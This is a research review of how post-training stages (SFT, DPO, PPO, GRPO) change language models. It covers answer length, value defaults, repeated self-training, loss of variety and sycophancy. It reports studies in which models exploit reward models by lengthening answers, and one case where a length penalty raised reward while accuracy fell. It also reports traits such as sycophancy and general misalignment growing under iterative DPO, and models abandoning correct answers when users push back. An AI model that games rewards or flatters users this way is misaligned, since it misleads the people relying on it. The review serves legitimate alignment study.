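On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Only 2% came from improvement among answers of similar length, and this figure is unreliable because few length bands contained answers from both before and after training. With three times the KL weight, the answers lengthened less and the share of the gain within length bands rose to 15%. On Stack, the SFT answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less reward to gain by making them longer.

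The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward at a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the SFT model's about as often as they preferred answers from ordinary PPO. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight SFT answers produced even longer answers that won less often.

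Rewarding length therefore seems to have improved the answers in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model could lengthen its answers with the least penalty by adding description. Without the KL penalty, the win rate from training on length alone fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

They also tried to stop answers from getting longer by strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, penalising length or leaving long answers out of training. The methods that worked on WebGPT kept answers to 120–128 tokens, about half the length under ordinary PPO, and judges liked them slightly less. Answers were still longer than the SFT model's in every successful run. Penalising length prevented the model from learning at all on two of the three datasets.

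These results led the researchers to blame the reward model more than PPO. When they balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the correlation between length and reward disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It had apparently learned very little about what people preferred apart from length.

### A length bias in the training algorithm

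Answers can also lengthen when the reward doesn't depend on length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, wrote increasingly long answers during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of such growth to how GRPO averages its loss, the quantity that training minimises. Many people had taken DeepSeek-R1-Zero's longer answers as a sign of deeper reasoning.

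GRPO applies an answer's advantage (its reward relative to the group's average) to every token in the answer, then divides by the number of tokens. The push on each token is therefore

advantage / length of the answer.

Suppose two answers to a question are both wrong, with an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000.

| | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Push per token if both are wrong | −0.01 | −0.001 |
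| Push per token if both are correct | +0.01 | +0.001 |

Training pushes down the probability of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly as that of the long one, and some of the lost probability can shift to the long one. Dividing by length therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the correct ones.

These effects can offset each other. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if correct and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths, the upward and downward pushes at each length cancel out. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, also consider the effect in GRPO modest because correct and wrong answers usually contribute about equally.

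The length bias matters more when either correct or wrong answers dominate training. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), training only on correct answers favours short ones, and training only on wrong answers favours long ones. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, applies clipping to whole answers and in practice discards more of the wrong ones, so correct answers dominate. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* compares the two algorithms on the same model with the same data and reward. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Multiplying each answer's loss by its length stopped the shortening.

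Liu, Chen and colleagues remove the bias from GRPO by dividing each answer's loss by the same constant, whatever the answer's length. Their version, Dr. GRPO, also drops an adjustment that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model on maths problems with both algorithms. Answers lengthened under both while scores were rising. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the improvement slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Some of the growth under GRPO was therefore unnecessary, but because Dr. GRPO makes two changes, the experiment doesn't show that length averaging caused all of the difference.

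All five open PPO codebases that they checked used the same averaging, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the algorithm may have caused some of the lengthening that they attributed to reward models.

According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), common software packages have since switched to dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight. But the problem hasn't disappeared. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, still recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer without becoming more accurate.

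### When reinforcement learning shortens answers

Reinforcement learning can also make a wordy model more concise without any reward for brevity. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which already reasoned at great length, and averaged its results over seven maths tests.

| Training | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,250 | 68.9% |
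| GRPO, rewarding only correctness | 5,998 | 70.6% |
| GRPO, with an extra push towards the shortest correct answers | 5,133 | 71.7% |
| GRPO, with a penalty based on fixed length limits | 4,311 | 67.6% |
| GRPO, with a penalty relative to the group's lengths | 3,967 | 64.4% |

Ordinary GRPO shortened the answers by 35%. Early in training, the shorter answers to a question were more likely to be correct, so rewarding correctness indirectly favoured short answers. This advantage faded as the answers shrank, but length penalties continued to favour shorter answers, and accuracy fell. The better method adds weight only to the shortest correct answer in each group, so it never rewards a wrong answer for being short.

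A crude length penalty can do much more damage. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in which a correct answer earned 1 point and each token subtracted 0.005. In 50 training steps, answers to school maths problems shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. On these figures, the model's average reward still rose from about 0.15 (0.539 − 0.392) to 0.21 (0.356 − 0.147).

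*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) concludes that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often hurts performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. More selective penalties can avoid this. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) mainly penalizes steps that do little to make the correct answer more likely. This method cut reasoning length by 56.3% on average while accuracy rose by 4.3%.

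Whether reinforcement learning makes a model wordier therefore depends on the reward, the algorithm and how long the answers were to begin with.

### Training towards one side of a value

Training that changes a model's default opinion may also affect whether the model can express the opposite one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) studied this with nearly 3,000 everyday questions, each offering two reasonable actions. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. For example, the choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open reflects how comfortable a person is with uncertainty.

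For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, making 12 runs per setting. They then used new questions to test which side the model took by default, whether it followed instructions to take either side, and whether it could recognise which action matched a described view. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 after SFT and after a later repair.

| | Before training | After SFT | After repair |
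|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the actions that match both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The change was nearly as large on questions about work and family, two topics the researchers had left out of training. On almost every question, the trained model chose the same action whichever side they asked it to take.

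The loss was much milder when the model answered in its own words. An AI judge rated how far these answers supported the requested side, on a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is full support. When the instruction opposed the model's training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model could still argue the other side, but less firmly.

Under RLHF, the default depended on optimisation pressure. The model took the trained side on 52% of questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and 92% at β = 1,000. Under weak pressure, it tended to stay on whichever side it had favoured before training. With unanimous raters, the typical reward gap between the two sides ranged from 0.08 to 0.50 points. Under the optimal-policy formula, training at β = 5 should therefore multiply the odds of the trained side by only about 1.5 to 12, which may not be enough to reverse a strong starting preference.

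The researchers also simulated raters who disagreed. At β = 1,000, the model favored the majority's side on 93% of questions when raters split 75 to 25, and on 70% when they split 55 to 45. These figures include questions on which the model favored that side only slightly. A model that reproduced a 75 to 25 split on every question would score 100%, so the 93% doesn't show that the model exaggerated the majority's view. The 70% seems to come from the reward models, which scored the majority's side higher on about two-thirds of new questions. Under strong pressure, the trained model mostly followed those scores.

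DPO changed GPT-4.1 mini's default almost completely at every level of pressure. The model still followed instructions to take either side on more than 80% of questions at the lowest pressure, but on fewer than 25% at the highest. A model can therefore have a strong default without losing the ability to take the other side.

Some of the RLHF results are hard to interpret. The multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of two answer letters, but after RLHF the models typically gave the two letters combined less than half of the total probability. In free text, models trained under the strongest pressure were easier to steer than those trained under weak pressure, the reverse of the multiple-choice result. But about a third of the strong-pressure models' free-text answers were malformed and excluded from the ratings. Each setting also had only one training run.

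Dierking and colleagues repaired the SFT models by training them further on questions that asked only which action matched a described view. This restored their ability to follow either instruction, in both free text and multiple choice, and left most of the trained defaults in place. But in one of the 12 runs, the trained default fell to 35%, so the repair largely undid the original training.

The repair suggests that the models failed to give the other side's answer more because they didn't recognise it than because they refused. However, the recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions, so the models may just have learned to handle that kind of prompt. A smaller experiment with US political survey questions also complicates the explanation, because SFT made models worse at following instructions (46% to 31%) but better at recognising each group's view (13% to 33%).

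Another remedy is to change the model's default views directly. The developer chooses a target mix of views, and training penalises the model when its answers depart from that mix. In two preliminary tests, this penalty moved the model's views on one dimension closer to the target, while reward training strengthened its preference on another dimension.

### Repeated training on a model's own outputs

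Traits might also build up over several generations if developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, general misalignment (such as giving reckless financial advice) and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. An operation is "idempotent" if repeating it changes nothing further.

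The first model learned a trait from a few training examples, and each later model was trained on the outputs of the one before it. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's score.

| Method | Starting point for each cycle | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
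| SFT on chat answers | Original model | Trait held steady or faded |
| Training on free-form documents | Original base model | Trait held steady or faded; it grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| DPO | Original model | Trait held steady or faded |
| DPO | Model from the previous cycle | Trait grew under a wide range of settings |

The few traits that grew under SFT did not do so reliably. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples, but nearly disappeared by the sixth cycle when it was trained on 26. The researchers repeated this run ten times with the same first model and different random choices, and the trait never grew. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model. With more data per cycle, traits lasted longer but didn't strengthen, and bliss persisted for 20 cycles.

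If a trait appears in 30% of the examples used for SFT, a model that copies them perfectly will show it 30% of the time, and one that copies them imperfectly will usually show it less often. In each DPO cycle, by contrast, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, which lacked the planted trait. The comparisons therefore always favoured the trait, and when each cycle continued from the last, the changes added up. When Roe and colleagues ran SFT in the same continuous way, they didn't see the same growth.

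The DPO result therefore depends on the assumption that users keep preferring the latest model's answers. This is plausible for a trait such as sycophancy if a company repeatedly updates one model using its users' ratings. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another. Restarting from the original model stopped most of the growth, but a developer who did this would also lose the improvements from earlier rounds.

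When a trait grew under SFT, the model usually became incoherent. The most superstitious model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, which a developer would notice at once. When a trait grew under continuous DPO, answers generally stayed readable, although sentences became much shorter. In the runs on superstitious optimism, the text also became less predictable at first, so the trait was spreading through varied answers rather than collapsing into a catchphrase.

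The experiments used only 12 test questions per trait, small datasets and often extreme examples of the trait. They show that imitation by itself doesn't normally strengthen a trait, but they can't rule out that it does so at the scale of commercial training.

### Which effects are specific to reinforcement learning

SFT can change a model's default opinion as much as RLHF can, and it can make the opposite opinion harder to bring out. A one-sided assistant is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning was used. In the values experiment, SFT produced the most complete change because every example took the same side.

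A trait grew repeatedly when the training comparisons kept favouring it and each round built on the last. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this, since DPO produced it too. But the formatting experiment suggests that learning from newly generated answers makes a model exploit a biased reward more fully, whether the algorithm is PPO or iterative DPO.

The leniency towards long wrong answers is more specific to reinforcement learning. It arises when an algorithm penalizes each wrong answer but divides the penalty by the answer's length. SFT has no such penalty because it only makes its example answers more likely. An SFT model can still become wordy, but by copying wordy examples.

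## Comparing training stages: loss of variety

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post from an AI safety company, helped spread the idea that RLHF makes models repetitive. It reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same noncommittal reply every time a user asked whether bugs are real. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while the base model davinci chose much more evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The post's original title attributed the difference to RLHF. Its author later learned that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction. By then the author had spent months discussing the model's oddities as effects of RLHF with dozens of people, and nobody had objected.

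OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a kind of SFT. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF. The follow-up post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found that text-davinci-003 didn't overproduce 97 the way the earlier model did. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's answers weren't consistently more varied than those of the two trained models.

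These findings don't rule out RLHF as a cause of lost variety. Some of the highly rated samples may have come from models trained with RLHF, in which case text-davinci-002 could have learned their habits. The follow-up also measured only how widely each model spread its probability over the next token. One commenter pointed out that a model can have many options at every word and still end every story the same way, and found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's.

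Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic comparison. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that Kirk's team found RLHF with PPO made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts, but found no meaningful difference for instruction following, so the effect depended on the task.

### Three ways to measure variety

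The most common measure of variety is embedding distance. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which gives 0 for the same meaning and about 1 for unrelated meanings. Researchers sample several answers to one prompt and average the distance over all pairs.

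The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. It arranges the cosines in a square table, divides by the number of answers, and takes the table's eigenvalues, λ:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ).

If the answers fall into separate groups with identical meanings, each non-zero eigenvalue is simply one group's share of the answers.

Clustering instead groups answers whose similarity passes a cut-off. The result is either the number of clusters or the single-cluster rate, which is the share of questions whose answers all fall into one cluster. The measures can disagree, as these examples with 16 answers show.

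| Answers to one prompt | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fifteen the same, one unrelated | 0.13 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Two unrelated groups of eight | 0.53 | 2 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 16 | 16 |

A cluster count can't distinguish the second row from the third. The single-cluster rate reflects only the first row, so a model could lose most of its variety without changing that rate.

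### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model. Three were the SFT, DPO and final RLVR versions of the Think assistant, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three were the same stages of the Instruct assistant, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from school maths to story writing. The researchers removed any written reasoning and measured the variety of the final answers only.

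The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Both assistants lost about two-thirds of the base model's variety, nearly all of it before reinforcement learning began. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so 16 answers from a finished assistant were, on average, equivalent to fewer than two distinct answers.

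The figure for Instruct's SFT stage covers two rounds of training, because its developers started from the SFT version of the Think model. The first round removed 62% of the base model's variety. The second, on different data, reduced the total loss to 38%, so SFT can also restore variety.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss in Think to the narrow range of sources for its examples, which came from only two reasoning models. Instruct's examples came from more varied sources. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't train models on data that differed only in the number of sources.

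Skobelev and colleagues ran experiments that make the explanation more plausible. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt match, or how similar they are on average, and divided the result for the model by the result for people. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough SFT on real survey responses, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and SFT moved both the high and the low ratios towards 1.

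They also prove that the gap between the two match rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the match rates differ by at most 0.1. The bound gives no information once the divergence reaches 1, which is likely for long answers because the divergence adds up over tokens. But the survey and programming results also support the conclusion that SFT moves a model towards the variety of its examples. Examples written by one or two other assistants may have little variety, so a model trained on them may have little too.

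### Where the loss occurs depends on the task

Averages over 15 tasks conceal large differences. These are some of the stage-by-stage changes for Instruct, again as percentages of the base model's variety.

| Task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about contested values | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| Story writing | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −20 | −53 | −1 |
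| Predicting a program's output | −9 | −63 | −3 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | −39 | +21 | −37 |

On stories and contested questions, most of the loss came at SFT, while on news summaries and program output it came at DPO. The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning reduces variety comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, where it removed 37% of the base model's variety, by far the largest loss at that stage on any task. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reward for correct answers concentrated probability on the most common correct method, which fits the drift towards common answers that Sinha and colleagues describe. However, part of the loss reversed an increase at DPO. The same kind of reinforcement learning also left Think's variety on GSM8K unchanged, though Think had little left to lose because it had already lost 70%.

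The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but this isn't strong evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because the training hardly changed the model on many tasks. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt, and the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%. An AI judge found their stories about as good as the base model's.

A better test is an RL-Zero model whose success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from below 20% to about 67% after extended training on programming. The overall variety of its answers didn't fall. Among its correct programs, a measure of structural difference dropped only from 0.590 to 0.576, although a measure based on code embeddings fell by about a quarter. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model much more capable while preserving a good deal of variety.

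All of the reinforcement learning in this comparison was RLVR, with no KL penalty. The DPO stage didn't rely on human raters either. It mainly paired a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and a GPT model judged some of the pairs for Instruct. These results are therefore weak evidence about RLHF, the method people most often blame. Kirk and colleagues tested RLHF and found a loss of variety in summarisation.

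### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Some of the variety that training removes consists of wrong answers. To separate this from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety over all answers and then over only the correct ones, using six tasks where a program can check the answer.

On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model. Among correct answers alone, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so these also became much more alike. The researchers attribute 57 to 64% of the loss of variety on maths tasks to this increased similarity among correct answers. They put the share at 83% for IFEval, which tests whether the model follows instructions about format, 38% for a set of basic Python problems and under 10% for HumanEval. Calculating the share from their reported distances for the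 finished Think model gives higher figures in some cases, about 70% for GSM8K and 65% for the Python problems. By either measure, removing errors explains nearly all of the loss on HumanEval and very little on IFEval.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, it gains less accuracy from sampling many answers and taking the most common one. This method raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56% to 80%, but added only 0.4 points to Think's 93%, because Think's 16 answers were nearly always the same. The method made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions.

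Stories have no correct answer, and the trade-off is between quality and variety. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had a Vendi score of 6.9, compared with about 2.6 for the two finished assistants, but the AI judge preferred the assistants' stories more than 97% of the time. The training helps a reader who wants one story, but a teacher reading thirty students' versions would notice the loss of variety.

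On the story task, a measure of variety in words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in Think, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that trained models express the same content in varied language. A base model that repeats itself within an answer would also score low on word and phrase variety, so the rise may partly reflect better writing.

They also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the sameness, by making the Think models answer directly. They report that this did not restore variety on any task, and conclude that the loss lies in what the model has learned. Their detailed results for summarisation don't fit that conclusion. Without reasoning, the finished model's distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts and from 0.09 to 0.22 on one set of news articles. The summaries also got much worse, so the extra variety may have been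 mostly bad summaries. The change was small on the other tasks.

### Sameness in the base model

Fortier and colleagues argue that the sameness among assistants is already latent in base models and that SFT only brings it out. If so, better SFT examples should help less than they would if assistants were alike because they had copied narrow examples.

As part of their evidence, they compared training stages on a hundred open-ended questions. The table shows the average similarity they reported, converted to embedding distance. These distances aren't comparable with those for Olmo 3 above, because the two groups used different embedding models.

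| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.210 | 0.178 | 0.169 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.188 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.294 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.268 | 0.181 | 0.185 |

Answers were already similar after SFT, and the questions with the most uniform answers at that stage still had the most uniform answers later. Fortier and colleagues describe the later changes as modest. That description is fair for RLVR and reasonable for DPO in Olmo 3, but in both Tülu models DPO removed about a third of the variety that remained. The comparison leaves out the base models, which need special prompts to answer questions, so it can't show how much variety SFT removed.

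To find out what SFT contributes, the researchers trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in a fixed format ("X is a Y"). None of the metaphors were about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The trained model usually called time a river and nostalgia a photograph, although the added metaphors contained neither image. On average, 39% of the model's metaphors for a topic used the most common image for that topic.

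They then added a single metaphor per topic and trained the model again. When the metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, the share reached only 1 to 12%. The model never adopted implausible images from food, such as time as a sandwich. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a pattern but not introduce one.

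The first half of that conclusion is well supported, and it matters for the case against reinforcement learning because one example was enough to amplify a mild preference without any reward. The second half is too strong. The model learned the sandwich metaphor when the researchers repeated it five to seven times in the training data, which was less than 1% of the examples. Commercial SFT data can contain the same habit thousands of times, so it could easily introduce patterns that the base model rarely shows.

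The other evidence comes from prompting base models without training them further. The cheerful assistant-style opening that made the Llama base model converge on rivers also led the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 to call time a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers, respectively. Answers on other topics converged less. Qwen3's most common image for nostalgia, a ghost, appeared in only 16% of its answers.

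Example metaphors in the prompt had a similar effect, but it depended on the examples. After three well-known metaphors, the Llama base model called time a river or a thief 99% of the time. After three less conventional ones, that fell to 29%, and the remaining answers used 26 other images. The model seems to match how conventional its prompt is rather than express one fixed preference.

SFT also didn't always bring out the same most common images as prompting. With the assistant-style opening, the Llama base model most often used a river for time and a shadow for doubt, and it still did after SFT. The most common image changed for the other three topics, for example from a bridge to a map for language. Fortier and colleagues suggest that base models hold several competing associations and that different training data may bring out different ones. They didn't examine the pretraining data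 directly, and in a preliminary check, an image's frequency in that data couldn't by itself predict which images were most common in the models' output.

### A case for blaming DPO

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of variety mainly to DPO. The evidence comes from the public SFT and DPO versions of Zephyr, an assistant built on the Mistral 7B base model. Each version answered each of 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times. Answers counted as the same if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters, so the method compares wording more than meaning.

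| Version | Questions with a single cluster | Average clusters in ten answers | Uncertainty per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 9.28 | 1.175 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 1.055 |
| After DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.776 |

The single-cluster rate rose from none of the 200 questions to three after SFT and eight after DPO, so it grew only slightly more at DPO. The average number of clusters fell by about 0.6 at each stage. The last column most strongly supports blaming DPO, since the model's uncertainty about each next token fell more than twice as much at DPO as at SFT.

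A second set of models showed no such effect. In Tülu 3 8B, the average number of clusters fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at SFT and rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. Only one question in 200 collapsed to a single cluster. Liu concludes that the loss of variety depends on the training recipe, including the choice of comparison data.

The exact rates deserve some caution. Liu reports that the single-cluster rate for Qwen3-14B rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity required to merge two answers increases from 0.3 to 0.5, although a stricter requirement should merge fewer answers and lower the rate. Comparisons that apply one fixed setting to every model are more informative than the rates themselves.

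### Why the studies disagree

Karouzos and colleagues and Fortier and colleagues both find that Olmo 3's answers to open-ended requests are already much alike after SFT, that DPO makes them somewhat more so, and that RLVR adds little. They disagree about whether SFT created the sameness. With ordinary prompts, the base model's answers were far more varied than the assistants', but an assistant-style prompt made some of them nearly uniform. Both results would follow if a base model can imitate many kinds of writer, including a predictable assistant, and SFT makes the assistant the default. That would also explain why Zhang and colleagues recovered much of Tülu 3's lost variety by asking for several answers at once.

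The results for Tülu 3 8B conflict more directly. Fortier and colleagues found that DPO removed a third of the model's remaining variety, whereas Liu found slightly more clusters after DPO and RLVR than before. One group used open-ended requests and the other used factual questions, and they also measured variety differently. If DPO teaches a model to express the same idea in more elaborate and varied language, embedding distance will fall while the number of clusters based on wording rises. In Qwen3-14B, clustering by wording put all ten answers in one cluster for 40% of TruthfulQA questions, and clustering by embeddings did so for 79%.

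Answer length strongly affects clusters based on wording. When Liu raised the limit on Qwen3-14B's answers from 40 to 200 tokens, the single-cluster rate on 50 questions fell from 32% to 8%. Longer answers can differ more in wording even if they make the same point. Post-training often changes answer length, so researchers comparing stages could mistake a change in length for a change in variety.

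Sampling temperature affects variety but can't undo the loss. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6. At the developers' recommended settings, with a temperature of 1.0, the base model's distance was 0.368 instead of 0.323. Measured against that higher figure, Think would have kept about 33% of the base model's variety instead of 38%. In Liu's tests, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered Qwen3-14B's single-cluster rate from 62% to 38%. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that a temperature of 1.4 changed little in text-davinci-002's output, and that at 1.9 the text soon turned to nonsense.

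Raising the temperature helps restore variety only if the sensible alternatives still have noticeably more probability than the unsuitable tokens. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 99.9% and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the rest equally. At T = 1.9, the leading token drops to about 33%, but the unsuitable tokens make up the other 67%.

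Prompts can affect variety more than temperature does. The model that favoured 97 gave a fairly even spread of random numbers when the prompt imitated a Python session, and was slightly less biased than davinci. Putting the same code in a chat format brought back much of the bias. A test that uses only chat questions therefore measures the assistant's default behaviour, which is what most users see, but it can't show that the model has lost the ability to vary its answers.

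Model families also differ too much for one to represent the rest. Using the same 200 questions and clustering rule, Liu found single-cluster rates of 28.5% for Qwen3-14B's assistant, 5.5% for a small Llama 3.2 assistant and 1.0% for a Mistral one. Qwen3-14B's base model had a rate of 1.0%, so post-training probably caused nearly all of the difference. But Qwen's developers haven't released a separate SFT version, so outsiders can't tell which stage caused the most severe collapse in the comparison.

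## Comparing training stages: flattery, caution, distress and reward-seeking

Researchers measured flattery before and after RLHF earlier than they did the other three traits, and the first two measurements disagreed. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) gave models a user's self-description that stated an opinion, then asked which of two positions the model supported. A model whose answers don't depend on the user's opinion will agree with it about half the time. Large models agreed much more often, and the rate changed little with the number of RLHF steps, including at zero steps.

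A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist then ran one of the same tests, on opinions about language-technology research, on OpenAI's models.

| Model | Training | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | SFT on highly rated samples | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | SFT on highly rated samples | 95% |
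| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 93% |

These base models hardly favoured the user's view. The most flattering model had no reinforcement learning, and its RLHF successor was no worse. But text-davinci-001 had the same kind of training as the most flattering model and scored only 60%, so the training method alone doesn't explain the higher score. Nostalgebraist suspected that the two models' feedback data differed.

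Readers then asked what "zero steps" meant in Anthropic's paper. Anthropic had previously prepared models for RLHF by training them to behave as if they had just read fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, and a model trained that way would not be a base model. Perez replied that the paper had skipped this step, so its zero-step models were base models. He agreed that the paper had tried only one prompt format, a dialogue between a human and an assistant. When Nostalgebraist tried Anthropic's exact prompt ending and a second way of counting agreement, OpenAI's base models still scored close to 50%.

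Both results may hold for the models tested, since the two companies trained on different text. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites a third case, in which Google's larger PaLM base models also tended to agree with the user and instruction tuning made them agree more.

### Following a claim and backing down

Later studies disagreed partly because they used one name for two behaviours. A model can go along with a claim in the prompt, or it can drop an answer it has already given when the user objects. Yao and colleagues measured both in 13 model versions from five open families, using multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly without either kind of pressure.

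They also separated the force of a suggestion from the firmness of the answer. The model's lead is

lead = log(probability of its own answer / probability of the suggested answer),

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and a wrong one 20%. Its lead is 1.25, so a push of 2 changes its answer. If training moves those probabilities to 98% and 1%, the lead becomes 4.6 and the same push changes nothing.

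Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large. Finished models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models, even though suggestions influenced them at least as much. A test that counts only changed answers would show this as a drop in flattery.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons between types of claim, and the difference went in the same direction in the base and finished models in 196 of 200 cases.

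Backing down in conversation changed differently across training stages. When the user doubted a correct answer without giving a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept it, and they almost never gave up the answers they held most firmly. Finished models typically dropped more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of the firmest. Backing down had already increased after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

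Naming an alternative answer had a stronger effect. Finished models adopted the user's wrong answer on 12 to 52% of questions when the user stated it first, and on 61 to 100% when the user stated it in reply to the model's answer. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every training stage after the base model.

Yao and colleagues conclude that post-training adds the tendency to back down instead of amplifying it. That is plausible for firmly held answers, but the base models did sometimes back down from loosely held ones, so "amplification" is more accurate there. The researchers could measure this in only some of the base models, because OLMo 2's base models stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

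### Which stage adds flattery

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied three tests to every training stage of three open models. The pushback test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer about maths or medicine as the user's objections grow more forceful. The opinion test comes from Perez and colleagues. The social test uses requests for advice and counts replies that validate the user emotionally, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's premise without question.

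| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
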